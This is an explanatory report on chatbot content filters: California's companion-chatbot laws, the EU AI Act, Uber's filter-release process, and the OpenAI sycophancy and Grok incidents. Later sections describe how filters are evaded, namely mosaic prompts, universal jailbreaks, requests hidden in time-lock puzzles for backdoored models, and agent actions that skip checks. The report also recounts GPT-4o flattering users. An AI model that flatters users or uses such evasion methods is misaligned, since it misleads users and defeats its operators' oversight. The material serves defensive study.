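### California's rules for companion chatbots

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with what a chatbot's filters must do. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may well fit this definition. A bot used only for customer service is exempt, so the law doesn't cover the bank's chatbot unless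 it also starts to offer companionship.

An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. In practice, the operator has to check both what the chatbot produces and what users write. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

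Starting on July 1, 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be counting. The office will publish the data, which will be easy to misread because the number of referrals, like the bank's block rate, isn't an error rate. An operator with few referrals may have few users in distress or a detector that misses most of them. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but sets no maximum rate of misses.

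The state has already amended the law. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, which creates "Adam's Law", presumably named after Adam Raine. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, affects filtering, monitoring and releases:

- Operators have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.
- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator has to assess the risks to children and document how it has reduced them. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it has to justify that.
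- Operators that admit children need reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest or flattering a child excessively.
- If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it has to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it notifies a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

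A substantial modification is an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. Switching off a self-harm filter would surely count, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt wouldn't. An operator that moves a threshold slightly will have to judge for itself whether the change is substantial, and should probably record its reasons.

Most of these duties start on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, but the act takes effect on January 1 of that year. The act also deletes the 2025 law's duties for users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and gives no later date for the deletion. California therefore seems to have neither the old rules for minors nor most of the new ones in the first half of 2027, although the suicide protocol is still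 required for users of all ages.

Industry groups objected to the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, the trade association TechNet was concerned about overlap with the 2025 law, and the American Innovators Network expected disproportionate costs for startups. The final text exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032, but not from the other duties.

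### The EU AI Act and NIST's profile

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring. A chatbot that only explains fees isn't high-risk, but it would be if the bank let it assess whether a customer is creditworthy.

High-risk systems must record events automatically. The provider of a system and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks may keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The organisation using the system must monitor it and suspend it if it becomes a risk, and the provider must run a monitoring plan for as long as the system is in use.

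Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. A chatbot that gave worse credit assessments to customers from one ethnic group would probably count as a serious incident, though a single false promise about a late fee would hardly qualify.

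The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not the system is classed as high-risk.

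The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. It describes twelve risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests more than 200 measures, such as reviews after incidents and a way to switch a system off. The profile is voluntary, but the bank could use it as a checklist and might cite it as evidence of reasonable care.

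California, the EU and NIST set no maximum rate of misses or false blocks, so the operator has to choose one and be able to explain the choice.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor asks, a year afterwards, why the bank's output filter passed the false promise about the late fee. The trace records the scores and the number of the policy version, 14. That number is useful only if the bank can still produce exactly what was in force that day:

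- the text of policy version 14, with the thresholds and the version of the filter itself
- the system prompt and the fee schedule as they read at the time, since both may have changed
- the test results for version 14, with the name of the person who approved it and the date
- any changes that someone made outside the normal procedure

AWS recommends keeping audit trails of policy changes as well as of the filter's decisions. The staff who release policies shouldn't be able to edit those trails, because they have the most reason to alter them.

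Rerunning the old message is a poor substitute for these records, because the model may answer differently and the provider may have retired the version that gave the original answer. The bank also can't reconstruct a decision by the provider's own classifiers. It can only record that the provider refused the request.

Adam's Law makes some of this compulsory for companion chatbots. Large operators that admit children need an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years after that. The operator must give the auditor access to all the documentation reasonably needed, and keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. The auditor must assess in the report whether the operator has put senior staff in charge of the controls and given them enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury.

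### From draft to tested candidate at Uber

Uber's release procedure, as Pal and colleagues describe it, produces much of this record as a by-product. The procedure starts when an assistant gets a new function, somebody finds a new attack, traffic changes, or reviewers confirm that the filter has made mistakes.

The engineers never edit a policy while it is running, even in shadow mode, but change a copy instead. When they apply a set of rules to an assistant, the system stores a copy of all four lists (what users may and may not ask, and what the assistant may and may not answer) that later edits don't affect. As a result, a half-finished edit can't reach customers, and a version number always refers to one exact text.

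Before anyone changes the copy, the engineers divide their examples into two groups. They use the first, the discovery pool, to work out what to change, and hold back the second for testing. Like the bank's reworded requests for a letter, the held-back examples show whether the filter has learned more than the wording of its examples. Near-duplicates in both groups would spoil the test, so the engineers keep variants of one attack in the same group, and do the same with messages from related conversations. They also limit how many examples can come from one source so that a single busy user doesn't dominate the test.

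The program that drafts changes works from the errors in the discovery pool. It can't alter the labels that mark which examples are legitimate. Otherwise, it could make a draft look better by relabeling the draft's mistakes as correct decisions.

The candidate has to pass three sets of examples:

1. The "golden" set contains clear cases that every version should get right. It catches changes that fix one fault and break something that used to work.
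2. The adversarial set contains jailbreaks, prompt injections and borderline cases. It catches a policy that has become too lenient.
3. The production set is a sample of real traffic. It catches a policy that works on tidy test sentences but fails on what customers actually type.

The engineers set minimum results for security, usefulness, reliability and speed before testing, so that nobody can lower them after seeing the scores. A candidate has to meet them separately on the golden, adversarial and production sets. A filter that classifies 99%, 99% and 90% of these sets correctly averages 96%, but it is wrong about one real message in ten.

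### From approval to full release

Someone independent of the work reviews every candidate before it goes live, because tests can't detect a mistake shared by the policy and the test labels. If the compliance department wrongly believed that the bank never issues letters confirming savings, the engineers would label all such requests as forbidden, and a filter that blocked genuine customers would get a perfect score. A reviewer who knows the product might notice the mistake.

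The review also matters because the rules are easy to change. Uber distributes an approved snapshot as configuration, so engineers can change one assistant's rules without reinstalling the software that serves all of them. Editing a few words can alter thousands of decisions within minutes, although it looks less serious than editing a program.

Next, the candidate runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and staff examine the cases where its decisions differ from the active policy's. In the bank's incident with policy version 15, the share of flagged drafts rose from 0.6% to 1.9%. On a sample of 50,000 drafts, that would have meant about 950 flags instead of 300. A reviewer could have read a hundred of the 650 extra drafts in less than an hour and found out whether they contained false promises or harmless mentions of money.

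Shadow mode can't show how customers react to a block, because no customer is blocked. Blocked customers may reword the question several times or all ask for a member of staff. A candidate that passes shadow mode therefore enforces its decisions on a small share of traffic first. If the bank had tried version 15 on 1% of its million daily drafts, the extra flags would have stopped about 130 answers a day, compared with about 13,000 at full release.

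If the limited release goes well, the same snapshot becomes the active policy for all traffic. Using one snapshot from test to release rules out untested last-minute edits. If something gets worse, Uber stops the release and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. This avoids a rushed correction, but it also brings back the old policy's faults.

AWS recommends a similar sequence for new chatbot versions: shadow a share of the traffic, compare the old and new versions on separate groups of users (an A/B test), and then release. But for guardrails, it suggests starting with strict settings in a limited environment and relaxing them as confidence grows. Uber's shadow mode suits updates to an existing policy, because it protects customers from false blocks while the older policy still guards the assistant. The bank would have no older policy at a first launch, so strict filters and a small group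 of users are safer.

Pal and colleagues don't report how many candidates fail at each step or how often Uber has to restore an old policy. Each step has a clear purpose, but a smaller company can't tell from the paper which ones are worth the effort.

### Why live traffic doesn't change the policy

Uber doesn't let live signals change a policy by themselves. One good reason is that when a candidate policy disagrees with the active one, these signals rarely show which is right. Software that treated every disagreement as the candidate's error would preserve the active policy's mistakes.

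Users can also manipulate the signals. If the bank's software automatically allowlisted frequent requests, someone with 200 accounts could ask for letters to landlords every day until the filter classed such letters as a normal service. A person reading the proposed rule, "the chatbot confirms customers' savings to third parties", would probably reject it, however common the requests seemed.

Even honest users can mislead an automatic system. A customer who is wrongly told that a late fee has been waived will be happier, until the fee is charged, than one who is correctly refused. If the bank adjusted its filter to maximise satisfaction at the end of each chat, the filter would start letting false promises through.

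### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI made a related mistake when training a model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

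This kind of training makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly. For the update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Several other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the problem worse together.

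The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered their concerns but released the update because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

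On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having an old version to return to limited the damage, but users had the faulty one for several days.

Uber's thresholds wouldn't have prevented this, since a threshold can only catch faults that a test measures. OpenAI's best warning was its testers' vague unease, but its procedure gave this too little weight. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

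The bank's filters check for insults, personal data and promises of money, so they would not catch a model that flattered customers. The bank can protect itself by staying on a fixed, dated version of the model and running its own tests before switching to a new one.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI stated on X that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change bypassed the company's review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

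xAI said the change broke its internal policies and bypassed its existing review of prompt changes. The company didn't name the person who made the change or explain how they did so. In a similar case in February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said then that an employee had added it without asking for approval.

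xAI announced three measures after the May incident. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, and set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automatic systems had missed.

The added checks are the most important of the three, provided that software enforces them. If the live system accepts only text with a second person's recorded approval, the review requirement doesn't depend on everyone's cooperation, and auditors have the record they would want. AWS similarly recommends secure processes for managing guardrail settings. Emergency changes need a quicker route that still leaves a record.

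Publishing the prompt lets outsiders notice a suspicious change, but only if the published text is the one in use. Publishing also helps attackers. When Pal and colleagues ran further tests in which language models tried to get past Uber's filter, nothing helped the attackers more than having the exact list of permitted requests. Even then, the filter blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable model. The added risk is moderate, and a company that has twice had unapproved instructions in its prompt may have good reason to accept it. An operator can also publish its rules in outline and keep the exact wording private, as California's law on companion chatbots allows.

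The measures didn't prevent the next failure, in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had given the bot old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. The update was active for 16 hours.

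## What filters cannot catch

Testing and review remove many of a filter's faults, but even a well-engineered filter has some. It usually has a fraction of a second to judge a short text, and part of what makes a message or an answer harmful may lie outside that text. Attackers can also study the filter's responses and try again.

### Every threshold is a compromise

The table shows how four thresholds for the bank's input filter might affect a day's traffic of 999,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 forbidden ones. The figures are invented, and the row for 0.80 matches the bank's first input filter.

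| Threshold | Misses | False blocks | Extra false blocks per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 1,998 | – |
| 0.80 | 50 | 9,990 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 49,950 | 999 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 149,850 | about 12,500 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Catching the first 150 extra messages causes fairly few false blocks, but catching the final eight wrongly blocks almost 100,000 customer messages. If the bank accepts up to a hundred false blocks to prevent one disclosure of a stranger's balance, it should stop at 0.80. It should choose 0.50 only if it accepts a thousand.

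A better classifier improves every row, but the bank still has to compromise as long as some legitimate messages get the same score as forbidden ones. How often they do depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that misuse is easier to defend against when the knowledge involved has few harmless uses. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for help with a nerve agent, but legitimate and forbidden messages to a bank are almost all about money.

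### Whose messages the filter blocks

An average rate of false blocks can hide large differences between customers. Suppose 5% of the bank's messages are in a language or dialect in which the filter wrongly blocks 6% of messages. If the overall rate is 1%, the rate for everyone else is about 0.7%, and the managers' chart of the overall rate shows nothing unusual.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies to hate speech, too many reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use among themselves) and too much text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed a lot of hate speech that used coded language. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems,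 because a stricter setting would block more harmless text and a looser one would pass more coded abuse. The audit used collections of hate speech rather than chatbot traffic, so the error rates for a bank's chatbot may be quite different.

Wording is also a poor guide to risk in messages about health. A customer may set off a self-harm filter by writing "these charges are killing me" or by asking whether travel insurance covers treatment after an accidental overdose. Legitimate scientific requests may likewise set off filters against biological weapons, a problem that mostly affects students and researchers.

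The bank can look for such differences before it releases a filter, for example by asking native speakers to write the same 1,000 legitimate questions in each language and dialect its customers use. A false-block rate of 1% would produce about 10 blocks and a rate of 3% about 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The bank can then collect more examples for the groups whose questions the filter wrongly blocks more often. A higher threshold for those groups would also reduce their false blocks, but the filter would miss more of the forbidden messages they send or receive.

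### The same words from different people

The question "How do I move money out of my mother's account?" could come from a daughter with power of attorney or from a thief. A classifier that receives only those words has to treat both people alike, however large or well trained it is.

The bank has the missing fact, because its records show who holds power of attorney. The chatbot can explain the procedure to anyone, and the software that makes the transfer can check the records. Giving the filter the whole conversation often helps too, as it did with code words in Anthropic's tests. But sometimes the right decision depends on what the person intends to do with the answer, which the bank has no record of.

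A user can also remove context deliberately by spreading a request over several chats. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "mosaic prompt". One of its examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands a ransom to unlock them. Many components of ransomware also occur in ordinary software, so a user could request them separately and assemble them later. A filter that checks one chat at a time cannot connect the requests.

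The bank could count suspicious requests per customer, but this works only if the pieces look at least slightly suspicious and the attacker stays with one account. But the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but add that the attacker might get the plan from the model itself. Mosaic prompts are therefore probably more useful to people with some expertise than to the beginners many filters are meant to stop.

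### A way past every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. By its December 2025 report, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. These attacks therefore largely avoided the loss of accuracy that Anthropic's researchers observed when attackers disguised their requests.

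The report's comparison of two systems released six months apart is more encouraging. On requests about biological misuse, an expert got past the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

That comparison covers two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute found much less progress elsewhere. Some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and some forbidden requests got an answer without a jailbreak. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because a user can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse.

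A more capable model doesn't solve this either. In data from a public attack contest, models' scores on a test of difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A capable model can be harder to protect if it understands a language or an encoding that the smaller model in the filter doesn't. A bank that upgrades its chatbot but keeps its old filter could create this gap without noticing. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

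The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, but testers have kept finding jailbreaks in newer ones. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours. Gleave mentions another that got the model's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

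An operator can add filters so that an attack has to get past several instead of one. This helps more if the filters make different mistakes.

### Three filters with one blind spot

Suppose the bank has three filters and each misses 10% of forbidden messages. If their mistakes are independent, a forbidden message gets past all three with a probability of

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

That is 0.1%, or one of the day's 1,000 forbidden messages. But if half of each filter's misses are messages that fool all three, at least 5% get through. More generally, if each filter misses a share *m* and a share *s* fools all of them, and their other misses are independent, then

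combined miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))³

With *m* at 10% and *s* at 5%, the result is 5.01%, so about 50 forbidden messages get through each day instead of one. Nearly all of that comes from *s*, so a fourth filter with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

Each layer also adds false blocks. If the three filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages and half of those errors are common to all three, the combined rate is about 2%. The bank would then wrongly block roughly 20,000 messages a day instead of 10,000.

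Filters can share blind spots when their developers train them on the same public collections of attacks, build them from the same language model, or use them to enforce the same incomplete policy. Three more classifiers enforcing the bank's first policy would all have passed the false promise about the late fee, even if each worked differently.

The best defense is to combine checks that work in different ways, as Anthropic did with its probe and text classifier. The bank can go further by combining a classifier with ordinary code, such as its check on who owns an account number. That check doesn't depend on wording, so a phrase that fools the classifier doesn't affect it.

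The bank can estimate *s* by running all its filters on the same forbidden messages and counting those that every filter misses. Even 100 messages are informative, because if the combined miss rate were 5%, the chance of finding no shared miss would be only about 0.6%. The estimate applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack may exploit a shared weakness that the test did not measure.

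### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers have tried to prove that no filter can be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that receives only the finished answer. They assume that the user can ask the model to transform the answer in any reversible way, for example by encrypting it, and that the model does this correctly. They also assume that the filter doesn't know which transformation the user chose.

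For any innocent-looking answer, some transformation turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer, and a user who knows how to reverse it could recover the forbidden text. If the policy forbids disguised texts as well as plain ones, a filter that must never let one through has to block every answer. Formally, the set of permitted answers contains either every possible text or none.

In practice, models make mistakes when they disguise their answers, and they make more as the disguise gets harder. A filter can also receive the user's instructions along with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result wouldn't apply to such a filter, though users could still collect harmless pieces in separate chats.

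A second argument applies to chatbots that produce code. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is still hard in practice.

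Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a result about input filters. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's parameters while in use. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can lock quickly but that takes everyone else a set amount of computation to open. In their version, the sender chooses two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and derives the key from

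*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *r* is a random number and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to square *r* and then square the result again, *t* times in a row, and that extra processors don't speed this up.

The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. A program that generates harmless prompts makes random choices between possible words. The attacker replaces the random numbers behind those choices with a forbidden request, encrypted with the time-locked key. The prompt that comes out still reads like any other harmless prompt.
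2. A specially built model works out which numbers produced the prompt, spends the time needed to open the puzzle, and carries out the request.
3. The filter doesn't have enough time to open the puzzle. Without the key, the encrypted request looks like ordinary randomness, so the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, Ball and colleagues can drop the assumption that the filter is faster than the model. No filter with a realistic amount of computing time can then find the hidden request.

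The paper's result for output filters also holds when the filter uses more computation than the model, but only if the harm is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. The paper acknowledges that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The bank's rule against promising refunds is much closer to that easy case, while an assistant that writes long plans or programs is closer to the hard one.

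Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may be contrived, since it searches innocent prompts for hidden puzzles. But they argue that flaws which once seemed artificial have later led to serious attacks. They cite a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such a model is. The result seems most relevant to an operator that doesn't trust the company that made its model, because someone has to build in the hidden behaviour.

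They also suggest that an operator that had a filter as capable as the model, and trusted it, could use the filter in place of the model. This argument is less convincing in practice, because a filter that only sorts messages into categories can't serve customers, however capable it is.

Both papers prove that certain guarantees are impossible under their assumptions. Neither estimates how often a filter would miss attacks on an ordinary chatbot, so both are consistent with a filter that stops 95% or 99.9% of real attacks. The proofs also leave several defences open. Ball and colleagues rule out relying on filters that have no access to the model's internals. Probes do have access, so the result doesn't cover them, but it doesn't show that they are reliable either. Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, such as limiting what each user can reach and monitoring users'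 behaviour. They also describe having people approve every possible input and output in advance. This would make most chatbots useless, but the bank could do it for a few important questions, such as how to report a lost card.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

A chatbot can give harmful answers even when nobody is attacking it. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website, running on Microsoft's Azure AI service, to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It wrongly said that in New York, landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash.

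A content filter checks for material such as threats, insults and personal data, and these answers contained none. They were polite, relevant and easy to understand. The city could have added a rule against legal advice, but explaining the law was the chatbot's purpose, so the rule would have blocked the correct answers along with the false ones. To block only the false ones, a filter would have to check each answer against the law.

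A grounding check may catch a wrong answer when the right page is available. For example, if a city page states that landlords must accept vouchers, an answer saying they can refuse them contradicts the page. But the check still makes its usual errors, and it can't help if the search retrieves the wrong page or the page omits an exception. For common questions where an error could have serious consequences, a lawyer-approved answer would be safer than a generated one.

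The city kept the chatbot online after the report and strengthened its warnings to users. A warning may make people more careful, but they still have to check for themselves what they came to the chatbot to find out. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down as part of an effort to save money.

### Actions that bypass the filter

The MyCity chatbot could only give advice. Many newer assistants can also use tools to send emails, change files or make payments. Kim and colleagues point out that in a simple chatbot, the only route for an attack runs from the user's message to the model's answer. Tools, stored memory and outside documents add routes that a filter on the answer does not cover.

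Text filters are also poorly suited to judging actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes all the files on a computer. A classifier such as Llama Guard judges the command by the text around it, without accounting for the fact that the deletion is irreversible. A series of steps can also be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. Reading a settings file, encoding text and sending data to a website are all normal, but in sequence they can be used to steal a password.

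Yang built a system that checks each action before it takes effect and looks for seven dangerous sequences. On 300 test cases, it chose the expected response 95.0% of the time. It reached 96.7% on another 630, but only after Yang had corrected the rules, so the second figure doesn't show how the system would do on new cases. Yang developed the system and the tests alone.

Even an accurate check cannot catch an action that never reaches it. In *guardscope*, published in November 2026, Toyoda, Leung and U measured which actions such controls check. They replayed the same 15 actions each time without a language model, so the results don't depend on what a model happened to do. Seven actions were calls to tools through the usual channels. The other eight included writing files, starting other programs, reading stored credentials and opening network connections directly. A separate sensor in the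 kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened.

One test combined the permission system of the software that runs the assistant with a gateway between that software and its tools. Together they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. The gateway added no coverage because the permission system already checked the same seven calls.

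A control inside the kernel checked seven of the eight other actions but none of the tool calls. Used with the first pair, it might cover 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination. The remaining action sent data directly over the network. In other runs, a plain network rule stopped both direct network actions without examining their content.

The figure of eight out of 15 describes a test list, so an operator can't infer from it what share of real actions goes unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues identify 15 routes by which an action can take effect, but their 15 test actions used only four. They based their conclusions about the other 11 on analysis of the designs. An action also counts as "checked" if a control had the opportunity to decide on it, even if the control decided wrongly.

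If the bank let its chatbot pay refunds, the safest place for a check would be the payment system, because every refund has to go through it, whether the refund starts with a normal tool call or an unexpected program. The payment system could require an employee's approval and refuse any refund larger than the fee the customer paid. The bank would still want an output filter, because the payment system can't stop the chatbot from promising a refund that the customer will never receive.

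### The case for using filters anyway

Filters make misuse more expensive. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tested four models with the same automated attacks and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimated how much an attacker using its software would need to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58 to develop. A successful attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

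These costs depend on all of a model's safeguards, including its training, so they don't measure filters alone. They also apply to an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI therefore calls its results a floor, not proof that a model is safe, and the jailbreak that Gleave reports for GPT-5.6 Sol supports this caution. Even so, a more than hundredfold difference in cost suggests that safeguards are useful even if someone will eventually get past them.

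Filters make attacks harder, but how much this protects people depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for help with a weapon can try several chatbots and use the weakest, so one company's strong filter may only send that person elsewhere. But a customer's balance is available only from the bank, so a weaker chatbot elsewhere is no help. For weapons, the UK AI Security Institute sees delay as the main benefit. Strong defences on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

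The impossibility proofs concern content deliberately hidden from the filter, for example in a cryptographic puzzle, so they don't apply to ordinary mistakes. Most customers aren't attackers, and simple checks can catch many errors, such as a customer typing a card number into the wrong box or the model making up a fee, even if a determined expert could get past those checks.

Operators can change a filter far faster than a provider can retrain a model, and that change can decide whether a product stays on the market. According to CybersecAsia, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic restored it with an updated classifier, which the company claims blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases.

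The 99% figure applies to one known attack, and reworded versions of it may still get through, but a quick fix gives engineers time to work on a broader one. At the bank, a simple check for the word "refund" could be running by the afternoon of the first complaint, and a trained classifier could follow.
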